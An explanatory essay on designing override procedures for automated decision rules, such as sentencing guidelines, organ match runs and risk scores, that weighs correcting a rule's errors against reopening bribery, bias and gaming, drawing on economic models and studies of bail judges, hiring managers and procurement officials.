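# Designing Override Procedures for Automated Decisions: How to Permit Correction Without Reopening Bribery, Bias and Gaming

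## What an automated rule promises and how an override can undo it

An override procedure lets people set aside the result of a fixed rule. Courts, transplant networks and welfare agencies use such rules to sentence, rank or select people, partly because a rule treats like cases alike and costs little to run. A rule also gives some protection against corruption, because nobody gains by bribing, pleading with or misleading an official who can't change the result. But any rule written in advance will sometimes give a wrong answer, so most institutions let someone correct it, and people again have a reason to bribe whoever holds that power.

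The housing authority in Fresno, California, used a lottery to choose at random which qualified applicants would receive federal housing benefits. The coordinator who managed the applicants' files would replace a selected applicant's name with another's in exchange for a bribe. She took bribes from 10 to 12 applicants, including $1,150 paid directly to her landlord and $500 to her utility company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Former Fresno Housing Authority Employee Pleads Guilty to Receiving Bribes from Applicants* (2017). The applicants were paying her to change the result after the draw, which she could do only because she had access to the files.

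A *decision rule* is a formula, algorithm or binding guideline that turns the recorded facts of a case into a decision. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the rule's result in one case. An override is *justified* if it corrects a real error of the rule, and *improper* if someone obtains it by bribery, favour, bias or pressure, or if an official grants it without good grounds. The Fresno switches were improper overrides even though they went through no override procedure, which gives auditors a reason to check who can change a result in practice as well as who has permission to. Such switches put at risk the rule's *commitment value*, which is the benefit an institution gains because people expect the rule's result to stand and so do not try to buy, pressure or game it.

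Computerising a rule does not by itself give it commitment value. At Roxse Homes, a subsidised development in Boston, the assistant property manager added unqualified people to a computerised waitlist and entered application dates of 2006 or 2009 for forms filled in during 2014 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Roxse Homes Workers Plead Guilty to Taking Bribes*, 2016). Even the strictest control on overrides would have missed this fraud, because it lay in the data entered into the list.

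### Why a promise to follow the rule is hard to keep

Suppose an agency announces a waiting list without exceptions, and then a family applies whose need the list's criteria clearly understate. The announcement has already had whatever effect it will have on other people's conduct. One exception would help the family and delay others only briefly, and a conscientious official will want to make it. Applicants can predict this, so they don't fully believe the announcement from the start.

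Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when it is made is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if people were certain that it would never put up dams and levees. Once the houses stand, however, protecting them makes sense. People foresee this, so they build their houses and get their levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from free use of it, but a government that withheld patents for that reason would weaken the incentive to invent.

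The general argument compares a government that waits until the second period to choose its policy with one that can bind itself in advance. Let x₁ stand for what people do at first, π₂ for the government's later decision and S for social welfare. The government that waits takes x₁ as a fact and chooses π₂ for its effects from then on. The government that binds itself also counts the term (∂x₁/∂π₂) · (dS/dx₁), which is the change in early behaviour caused by expecting π₂, multiplied by the effect of that change on welfare. The two choices agree only if this term is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that the argument does not depend on officials being short-sighted or ignorant. People must only have some idea of how officials will decide.

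For overrides, x₁ is applicants' lobbying, coaching and bribery before an official rules on their case, and π₂ is the official's readiness to make exceptions. How much an institution should worry about its promise depends a good deal on who its applicants are. The extra term is probably large where the people affected know how exceptions work and return with case after case, as transplant hospitals and defence lawyers do, but it may be close to zero for a claimant who applies once and has never heard of the override.

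### The three channels an override reopens

The first channel is bribery. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in a study of why central authority is costly, observe that discretion over decisions other people care about creates a temptation to offer or solicit payment. They point out that the bribe itself is only a transfer of money. The harm comes from the decisions it distorts and from the loss of trust once people know that decisions are for sale. An official can also block a good decision until someone pays, so an honest applicant with a strong case may face a demand too. The price will depend on what the decision is worth to the applicant and on the official's risk of detection.

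An override made in return for a bribe can look justified. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, reports in *Former Manager of Colony Arms Apartment Complex Pleads Guilty to Bribery* (2018) that the manager of Colony Arms, a federally funded apartment complex in Detroit, took cash to move people up a long waiting list. One of those who paid was a homeless woman living in a shelter with two small children. An honest manager might have wanted to move the same family up without a bribe, and an auditor who checks only whether the beneficiary was in need could not tell the two decisions apart.

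An override can also let in bias without any bribe, and the reviewer may be unaware of it. A reviewer who finds some applicants more credible or sympathetic than others will grant them more exceptions, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) warns that discretion can let people inject new forms of inconsistency and bias into decisions. The rule may be biased too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2021) describes the hope that AI can serve as an unbiased agent against corruption, but cautions that algorithms trained on biased data reproduce and worsen the bias. An override can correct that kind of error in a single case, but it can also add a second bias that varies from reviewer to reviewer and is harder to measure than the bias in a formula that anyone can rerun.

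Gaming works even on a reviewer who is honest and fair. Decision makers have to rely on others for information, often the same people the decision affects. Milgrom and Roberts give the examples of employees who polish their credentials for a promotion at the expense of their current work, and of the US Congress, which must judge military spending requests on information from the military. An applicant for an override is in the same position. The rule uses a fixed set of recorded facts, but a reviewer hears the applicant's account, which the applicant can tailor to that reviewer.

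Fixed rules can also be gamed, and Iakovlev (2026) argues in *Adversarial Elicitation* that some discretion can reduce this. In the model, an applicant who always wants a higher award sends a message to a decision maker. With probability χ, the decision maker's response follows a plan she announced in advance; otherwise, she responds as she thinks best given what the message reveals. If χ is 1, she must follow the plan even when applicants send messages unrelated to the truth, so she can guarantee herself no more than she would get with no information. If χ is below 1, she can announce a plan that gives a higher award for one message. Applicants will then send the other message only if her discretionary response to it makes up the difference. With a well-chosen plan, that happens only when the messages carry information. The best arrangement in the model still leaves most decisions to the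 plan.

This is a serious objection to the view that less discretion always means less gaming, but it applies only under limited conditions. Iakovlev assumes that applicants do not all send the same message. The model also assigns discretion to cases at random, so no applicant can ask for it, and the person who exercises it wants only what the institution wants. An override that applicants can request from an official who might take bribes meets neither of these last two conditions.

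### Why the expectation of overrides is costly in itself

Even an override granted once in a thousand cases may do considerable harm. Milgrom and Roberts argue that intervention is harmless only if the decision maker has the authority to intervene, wants to do so only when it is appropriate, and can consider and reject requests without changing how anyone else behaves. An honest institution may meet the first two requirements, but the third is difficult because people respond to the chance of an override, and they have already made the effort by the time they are refused. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a year and grants five exceptions. If 300 applicants each spend ten hours on a plea, they spend 3,000 hours competing for five exceptions, and the reviewers must still read all 300 pleas.

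Milgrom and Roberts call such losses influence costs. They include the wasted effort, the worse decisions that follow from slanted information, and the harm done by the defences, since an institution that stops listening to applicants to discourage lobbying also loses true information. Resolving to ignore all pleas fails, as the agency's promise of no exceptions did, because the institution will want to act on a good plea when one arrives. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, concludes that an efficient organisation limits discretion above all where a decision matters greatly to the people it affects and little to the organisation. The choice between two similar patients for one kidney fits that description closely.

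Forbidding overrides would prevent them from being used for bribery, bias or gaming, but it would also leave every error of the rule in place. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models caseworkers who can depart from a standing rule. There, most opportunities for an override bring a modest improvement, but a few bring a very large one, as when a housing override averts an imminent safety crisis. A design that allows only large corrections would keep much of the benefit. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) reaches a similar design for delegation in general. The agent may stay at a default or move into a permitted range that begins some distance away from it. The gap rules out small departures, and the top of the range limits how far the agent can go.

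### Three settings

US federal judges use point-based guidelines when sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) lists 43 levels of offense seriousness and six categories of criminal history. The Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* describes how a court finds the base level for the crime, adjusts it for matters such as the defendant's role or acceptance of responsibility, scores the criminal record and reads a range off a table. The range was mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the system violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found and no defendant had admitted. The guidelines have been advisory since then (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Sentencing Process*).

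A *departure* was a sentence outside the range on grounds that the guidelines recognised. A *variance*, available to judges since *Booker*, rests on the broader sentencing factors that Congress wrote into statute. Judges came to prefer variances, and the Commission deleted departures from the manual effective November 1, 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). "Departure" is therefore a historical term, but it covers the overrides made when the guidelines were binding. The Commission also amends the guidelines, usually each November, but an amendment is not an override because it corrects the rule for everyone.

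In organ allocation, the rule is the *match run*, a computer-generated ranking of the transplant candidates for a donated organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network writes the ranking policy, and the staff who place an organ must offer it to patients in order. People can intervene at two points. Before the ranking, a transplant hospital can file an *exception request*, asking that a patient rank higher than the standard score or criteria allow. After the ranking, someone can violate the policy by giving the organ to a person other than the next eligible patient, which is called *out-of-sequence allocation*. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* that officials identify these cases through the codes that record why a patient was skipped, such as donor medical urgency, expedited placement or "other". Federal rules let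 a transplant centre redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but the health department's position is that they give no such power to the organisations that recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

Risk scores in courts and public agencies estimate how likely an event is, such as a defendant committing a new offence or a child coming to harm. Developers fit a formula to past cases, and the formula then calculates a score for each new case from facts supplied by staff or a database. Well-known examples are COMPAS, used in US courts, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in child welfare in Pennsylvania. The score is usually advice, so an official can override it by deciding otherwise, often without asking anyone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) distinguishes automation bias, which is following a score too readily, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it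 too readily. Commitment value is weakest here because the people being scored know from the outset that a person will decide.

### The designs

The simplest design allows no overrides and accepts the rule's errors. An institution can instead limit who may request an override and on what grounds, for instance by hearing only claims that the rule did not account for a specific fact. A *supermajority panel* is a group of reviewers that can approve an override only by more than a simple majority, such as four of five. A waiting period delays an approved override for a fixed time so that others can object first. An emergency bypass lets one person override the rule immediately and sends the decision to reviewers afterwards. Publication and audit put every override and its reasons on a record that outsiders can check. Review on appeal leaves the rule's result standing unless someone takes it to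 a higher body. The *standard of review* sets how much that body defers to the original decision, from full reconsideration to correcting only clear abuse.

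## Weighing the value of binding the decision against the cost of its errors

Forbidding overrides makes sense if their misuse would do more harm than the errors they would correct. The case for a ban rests largely on the premise that less discretion means less corruption. Researchers have tested this premise in public purchasing and environmental inspections by comparing officials who must follow a fixed procedure with officials who have discretion. These studies don't concern overrides of a formula.

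### Purchasing in Hungary and the Czech Republic

Hungarian agencies used to award most public contracts by open auction. A 2011 law let them use an invitational procedure instead for goods and services they expected to cost less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). The agency had to invite at least three firms but could choose which ones. It also estimated the contract's value itself, so it had some control over whether it needed to hold an auction.

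In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) studied about 51,000 contracts from before and after the change. The share that agencies awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5% to more than half. A large spike of contracts also appeared just below 25 million forints, with a shortage just above. The pattern looks much the same when Szucs adds up each agency's contracts with each firm over a year, so many agencies seem to have bought less in order to choose who could bid, rather than just splitting large projects into pieces.

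Near the limit, contracts that agencies awarded by invitation cost about 9% more than auctioned ones, relative to the estimated value, and went to firms that were about 32% less productive. Discretion caused only part of this difference, because agencies chose which side of the limit to be on. A corrupt or incompetent agency may pick a poor contractor even in an auction, and such agencies had the most reason to stay below the limit. Szucs corrected for this by using auctions from before the reform to estimate how the mix of agencies had changed, and found that discretion raised prices by 8% and lowered the winning firms' productivity by 12%. A model with stronger assumptions about what agencies want gave 6% and 10%. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), also finds higher prices and less productive contractors, though the productivity estimate has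 a wide margin of error.

Political favouritism explains part of the demand for discretion. When a firm with ties to the governing party took part, agencies were willing to give up an additional 25 percentage points of contract value to get discretion. A wish to avoid paperwork would not depend on who was bidding. However, Szucs did not observe bribes; the model assumes that the winning firm pays the agency a share of the price and that connected firms pay a larger share.

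Even so, the best policy in Szucs's simulations was to allow discretion on contracts below around 6 million forints (about $21,000), rather than abolish it. The agencies that most wanted discretion tended to choose unproductive firms, and a low limit led them to shrink their contracts to fit beneath it, so less public money went to those firms. With a limit above about 15 million forints, the direct harm from discretion outweighed this gain. An institution that allows overrides only in minor cases should expect applicants and officials to respond similarly, by describing cases as minor so that they qualify.

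Favouritism is costly in Czech procurement too. Baránek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that favouring politically connected firms raised contract prices by 6% of the estimated cost without improving quality. The harm was smaller where a higher level of government added oversight. An institution may therefore be able to curb favouritism by supervising its officials' choices, without taking those choices away.

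### Inspections in India and purchasing in Pakistan

An Indian environmental regulator used its own judgement to decide which industrial plants to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants and assign the extra visits at random. If the draw is honest, nobody can bribe an official to be left off a random schedule. Yet the plants in this group complied only slightly better than the others, and the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

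The regulator had been inspecting half of all plants less than once a year, and those it expected to be the dirtiest sometimes ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution by three times more than the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about each plant's pollution. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution and not bribery, so some owners may still have paid to avoid a visit, but the regulator's judgement was worth having even if they did.

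In Punjab, Pakistan, the economists Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat ran a field experiment with about 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices. Auditors had to approve the purchases before the government paid for them. The researchers shifted authority from the auditors to some of the buyers, and prices fell by about 9% with no loss of quality. Prices fell more where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It suggests giving officials more autonomy and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

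The strict procedure in Punjab did not eliminate discretion, because the auditors could still decide how long everyone else waited. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment has good reason to charge more. Designers of override procedures can make the same mistake by adding approvals, since anyone who must approve an override can also delay it.

The Indian regulator knew things about the plants that a random schedule ignored, whereas some Hungarian agencies used their freedom to help political allies. Dybvig and Fu (2019), in *Tigers and Flies*, model how both expertise and corruption affect the amount of discretion worth giving. A senior official lets a junior one choose any decision within a fixed range. The junior official knows more about each case but may have a corrupt reason to prefer a different decision. Let σ measure how widely the decision the senior official would want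 varies from case to case, i the share of that variation (its variance) which the junior official's information captures, and γ the spread of the junior's corrupt preferences. The alignment between the two officials is then

β = 1 / (1 + γ²/(iσ²)).

It is close to 1 if the junior official is expert and has few opportunities for corruption, and close to 0 if such opportunities are plentiful. The senior official sets each end of the range at the average decision the senior would want in the cases where the junior would like to go further. With σ = 1 and the default decision at zero, this gives the following ranges.

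| Spread of corrupt preferences (γ) | Share of variation the junior can see (i) | Alignment (β) | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.87 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | −1.86 to 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.90 to 0.90 |

Halving the spread of corrupt preferences more than doubles the range for a fully informed official but barely widens it for one who can see only half the variation. An institution that polices its reviewers well but tells them little about the cases should therefore keep them close to the rule. Dybvig and Fu also conclude that strict rules and anti-corruption work are substitutes, so each is worth less once the other is in place. They warn that if a senior official is corrupt, cleaning up only the junior ranks can make society worse off, because the juniors then serve the senior's corrupt aims more faithfully.

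### When a bribe is worth paying

Let V be an applicant's stake, meaning the most he would pay for an improper override, and let m be the number of people he must pay. Each of them goes to some trouble k to carry out the procedure, and faces a chance p of detection and a penalty F. None of them will accept less than k + pF, so the applicant pays only if

V > m(k + pF).

Suppose a single official can grant an override with no effort, so that m = 1 and k = 0. If the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty is $100,000, she will want a bribe of at least $5,000. Suppose stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000, which makes small stakes common and large ones rare. The share of would-be bribers with a stake below $5,000 is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The risk of punishment deters this group, and the other 61% pay.

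The 39% figure overstates the protection, because the people who give up have the least at stake. Their stakes add up to only about 9% of the total. Those who still bribe have an average stake of $15,000, and their overrides are likely to do the most damage. Deterring 90% of would-be bribers would take an expected penalty of about $23,000, so with the same $100,000 penalty, the institution would have to detect 23% of bribes instead of 5%.

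The formula treats bribery only as a matter of money. Many officials would refuse a bribe of any size, so the formula probably exaggerates the problem in an honest service. It may understate the problem where officials deal repeatedly with the same lawyers or hospitals, because they learn whom they can trust to keep quiet. The chance of detection is also hard to estimate, since an institution knows only about the bribes it has discovered.

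A ban on overrides would stop the remaining 61% from buying one, although some might bribe a clerk to alter the records instead. The institution must weigh this benefit against the errors that a ban would leave uncorrected. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a year by formula and gets 20 of them badly wrong. Reviewers would correct ten of these errors, and each correction is worth $30,000, for a total of $300,000. Suppose also that 25 applicants would consider a bribe and that each improper override does $12,000 of harm. At the 5% chance of detection, about 15 of them pay, causing about $180,000 of harm. If applicants and staff also spend $60,000 worth of time on pleas, overrides cost about $240,000 in total. That is less than the $300,000 benefit, so the office should allow them.

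If the chance of detection is only 1%, the official will accept a bribe of $1,000 and about 23 of the 25 applicants will pay. The total cost rises to about $330,000, and a ban becomes the better choice. A ban is also better if the chance of detection is 5% but reviewers correct seven errors instead of ten, because the benefit is then only $210,000, which is less than the cost.

### Making each override costly

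An institution can also keep the power to override but attach a penalty to using it. The economist Susanne Lohmann analysed this arrangement in 1992 with a model of a central bank. A government wants people to expect low inflation, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. She keeps inflation low but does too little in response to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing her at a fixed penalty, which might be political embarrassment. After an ordinary shock, the penalty would outweigh the benefit of dismissing her, so everyone expects her decision to stand. After an extreme shock, dismissing her would be worth the penalty, and because the banker can foresee this, she gives way just enough to keep her post.

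The same reasoning applies to a decision rule. Suppose the harm from following the rule is the square of its error e, and an override costs c. Overriding is worthwhile only if e² exceeds c. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and c is 4, officials will override only when the error is larger than 2 in either direction. Fewer than 5% of cases meet this test, but they account for about 26% of the rule's total harm.

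In Lohmann's model, the government gets its way in a crisis without incurring the override cost, because the central banker gives in first. A formula, however, doesn't change its result to avoid an override, so the institution incurs the cost c every time it overrides. In the example, these costs offset about 70% of the harm avoided, leaving a net gain of only about 8% of the total harm. An override with no cost would do better on this measure. The reason to impose a cost is that other people will waste less effort on pleas and bribes if they expect officials to refuse ordinary requests.

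To have that effect, the burden must fall on the official who grants the override. It then acts as k in the bribery condition. If granting an override takes time and trouble worth $2,000 to the official, the smallest bribe she will accept rises from $5,000 to $7,000, which deters about half of would-be bribers instead of 39%. But only a briber can compensate her for the trouble. An honest official may therefore refuse a modest correction that the applicant deserves, while a corrupt one will still grant an unjustified override to anyone with enough at stake to pay the larger bribe.

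Allowing overrides only in extreme cases can also fail because nobody can list every such case in advance, so an official who wants to override an ordinary decision can call it extreme. People may also create an emergency because they expect an override. Suppose that building a levee on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain would do a government the same political harm however many houses it protected. The government might accept the loss of ten houses to avoid that harm, but it is unlikely to accept the loss of ten thousand. If enough people expect a levee and build houses there, the government will build it, as they expected.

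### A small chance of human judgement

Iakovlev's argument that some discretion can reduce gaming concerns rules that depend on what applicants report about themselves. It uses a cheap-talk model, in which applicants can report anything without effort or penalty and the decision maker cannot check what they say. For example, suppose applicants are either low or high in merit and awards range from 0 to 1. The institution wants to give 0 to low applicants and 1 to high ones, but every applicant wants as much as possible. Half the cases, chosen at random, go to a human reviewer, who gives the award she thinks is right given the report. The rule decides the rest, giving 0 to anyone who reports "low" and 1 to anyone who reports "high".

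Applicants will use both reports only if they are worth the same. Under the rule, reporting "high" brings 1 more than reporting "low". The reviewer must therefore cancel the difference by giving 1 to applicants who report "low" and 0 to those who report "high". She will do this only if she is certain that the "low" reports come from high applicants and the "high" reports from low ones. So applicants report the opposite of the truth, each report is worth ½ on average, and the reviewer can tell exactly which applicants are high and which are low.

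This arrangement produces many errors when the rule decides half the cases, because the rule gives the wrong award in every one of them. However, human review can be much rarer. If the rule decides a share χ of the cases, its two awards need to differ by only (1 − χ)/χ, which is about 0.01 when χ is 99%. Having a human decide one case in a hundred is enough to keep the reports informative, and the rule's awards no longer have to be so badly wrong.

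The rule can make only limited use of the information, because it must offer applicants almost the same value whatever they report. The institution benefits when the applicant values two options equally but the institution does not. Iakovlev gives the example of a company auditing a risk-averse bank. The bank in this example values a guaranteed score of one-ninth as much as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a perfect score and a two-in-three chance of zero. The auditor can offer the gamble to banks that report high standards and the guaranteed score to the rest. A court or benefits agency would find such a lottery hard to defend.

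The gains in Iakovlev's numerical examples are also modest. An insurer that learns nothing from its applicants gets a payoff of about 0.21, and partial commitment guarantees it about 0.23. A fully binding rule could bring 0.27, but only if applicants choose to report truthfully. In a variant with different preferences, the guaranteed payoff is 0.24, barely above the 0.238 the insurer would get without reports.

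These guarantees assume that applicants do not all send the same message, which none of the mechanisms in the model can prevent. Iakovlev cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid doing so, but professional advisers could easily coach a group of applicants to send the same message. An auditor can check for this by measuring how much the messages vary.

The argument also fails if applicants can ask for the human reviewer. In the example with two kinds of applicants, someone who reported "low" and requested a review would get 1 for certain instead of ½ on average. Low applicants would do the same, so everyone would report "low" and the reviewer would learn nothing. A random draw avoids this because the chance of review is the same for every report. But the draw would not work with bribery, because a bribed reviewer decides based on the payment, so applicants have no reason to make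 their reports informative.

The model therefore supports rare and unpredictable review. An institution could draw one case in a hundred after all the reports are in and have a reviewer decide those cases afresh, with no way for applicants to request or avoid a review. This would leave about 99% of the rule's errors uncorrected, so it could not replace an override procedure, but it would offer little opportunity for bribery. Before the draw, an applicant with a $10,000 stake has only a 1% chance of having his case reviewed, so a bribe is worth at most $100 to him. Once he knows that the reviewer has his case, a bribe is worth the full $10,000, so the institution should keep the draw and the reviewer's name secret until she has decided.

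## Testing whether human overrides improve decisions

A reviewer who can correct a rule's errors can also replace a correct result with a wrong one, even if nobody has bribed or pressured her. An override right is worth having only if the people who hold it prevent more harm than they cause. Their reasons will rarely show whether they do, because the reasons for a mistaken override can sound as good as those for a justified one. To find out, an institution has to compare how cases turned out with how they would have turned out under the rule.

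### The missing outcomes

This comparison is difficult because a decision often prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court if released, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Suppose a rule would release 80 of 100 defendants. A judge also releases 80, but she detains ten whom the rule would have released and releases ten whom it would have detained. Seven of the 70 defendants whom both would release miss a court date or commit a new offence, as do three of the ten whom only the judge would release, so the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The rate under the rule depends on how the ten defendants she detained against the rule would have behaved if released. It could be anywhere from 7 in 80 (about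 9%), if none of them would have misbehaved, to 17 in 80 (about 21%), if all of them would have. The court therefore cannot tell from its records whether the judge did better or worse than the rule.

Random assignment of cases can fill the gap. Suppose a colleague receives a similar group of defendants by chance and releases all 80 whom the rule would release. If nine of them misbehave, the rule's misconduct rate is about 11%, and the first judge did slightly worse. This comparison works only if cases are assigned by chance. If the court sends the colleague its minor cases, her results can't be used to estimate how the ten defendants in jail would have behaved.

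For the test to be fair, the judge and the rule must release the same number of people, which is 80 in this example. A more cautious judge, who detains more people than the rule does, may see less misconduct because fewer defendants are free, even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this method to 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge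 a defendant faced.

For each judge j, the researchers estimated

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Aⱼ,

where Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released and Aⱼ is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive Δⱼ means that she did worse than the algorithm. To find Aⱼ, they took the defendants below a given score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them. The random assignment made a great difference here. Without it, the data would have fitted any answer from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

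With it, the estimate was 90% (standard error about six percentage points). On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 points, or about 15%. Following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, although this figure is much less certain.

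The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. An error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change that figure by about six points, so it is a rough guide, but it suggests that the judges detained many of the wrong people.

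About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as criminal history. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

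The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges set money bail more often and were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or pretrial supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. Part of their advantage may come from helping defendants comply, rather than from predicting who will comply.

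The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, whereas the better judges' rate hardly changed. Most of the additional defendants they detained were ones the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct did not noticeably fall.

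The number of people who can beat a rule also depends on how good the rule is. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the rule rose to 95%. An institution that improves its rule should test its overrides again, because reviewers who improved on the old rule may be unable to improve on the new one.

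### Hiring managers

Employers face the same question when a manager prefers an applicant whom a test rates poorly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone. Retention mattered a great deal to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and half of their workers left within about 99 days. Introducing the test increased job tenure by about 25%.

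The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made, given who applied and how many jobs there were. This exception rate averaged 22%. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with about 6% shorter tenure among the people hired, even when comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

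The study could also observe some of the missing outcomes, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired the same person in a later month. Once hired, green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions, so the exceptions do not seem to have been better workers who left sooner.

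Hoffman and colleagues could not see which applicants received job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The study did not assign exceptions at random, so it shows that managers who made more overrides did worse than those who made fewer, but not that a ban would have been best. A manager's impression may also be more useful in jobs that involve teamwork or complex tasks.

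Among the bail judges, by contrast, how often they overrode decisions did not predict skill. Counting overrides is therefore a poor way to identify bad reviewers, because a reviewer who rarely overrides may choose the wrong cases, and one who overrides often may be correcting a bad rule.

### Officials with aims of their own

Whether an override is an error depends on the institution's aims. Bail judges have one lawful aim, but sentencing judges may also consider how much the offender is to blame.

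In 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for certain people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The score recommended the lowest-risk offenders for diversion, such as probation instead of jail, but judges did not have to follow the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were much alike apart from the recommendation. Those recommended for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended.

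The researchers then compared eligible offenders with others, before and after the change. Overall incarceration of eligible offenders stayed about the same, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young offenders. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young people tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less.

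Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, adjusting for differences between judges. Young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders, and Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than others. The tradition of leniency towards youth might justify the first gap but not the second, although court records may omit some relevant differences between cases. A policy that permits overrides for reasons outside the rule can therefore allow both mercy and bias, and evaluators cannot tell them apart using average reoffending rates.

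Full compliance with the score would also have had a drawback. In simulations, it raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with the actual rise of four points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for youth. Whether incarceration falls depends on how judges are assumed to comply. Average sentences fall in all four alternative simulations in the appendix, but the incarceration rate falls in only three and rises in the other.

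The Virginia score was also a weak predictor. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model with more information reached only 59%. Following the score more closely would probably have done little to reduce crime, so the Virginia results are not strong evidence that overrides discarded good predictions.

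Stevenson and Doleac suggest that other researchers may have mistaken deliberate leniency for poor prediction, including in bail. This is a reasonable objection to the finding by Angelova and colleagues that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. However, if leniency towards the young fully explained that finding, judges should do well when the test includes only young defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeated their test within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The overall proportion also stayed at about 90% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

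Judges may also want to avoid blame. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges in competitive elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Recommendations can also shield officials from blame for leniency. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. A low override rate may therefore mean that officials are protecting themselves rather than agreeing with the rule.

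### Whether human oversight gives false comfort

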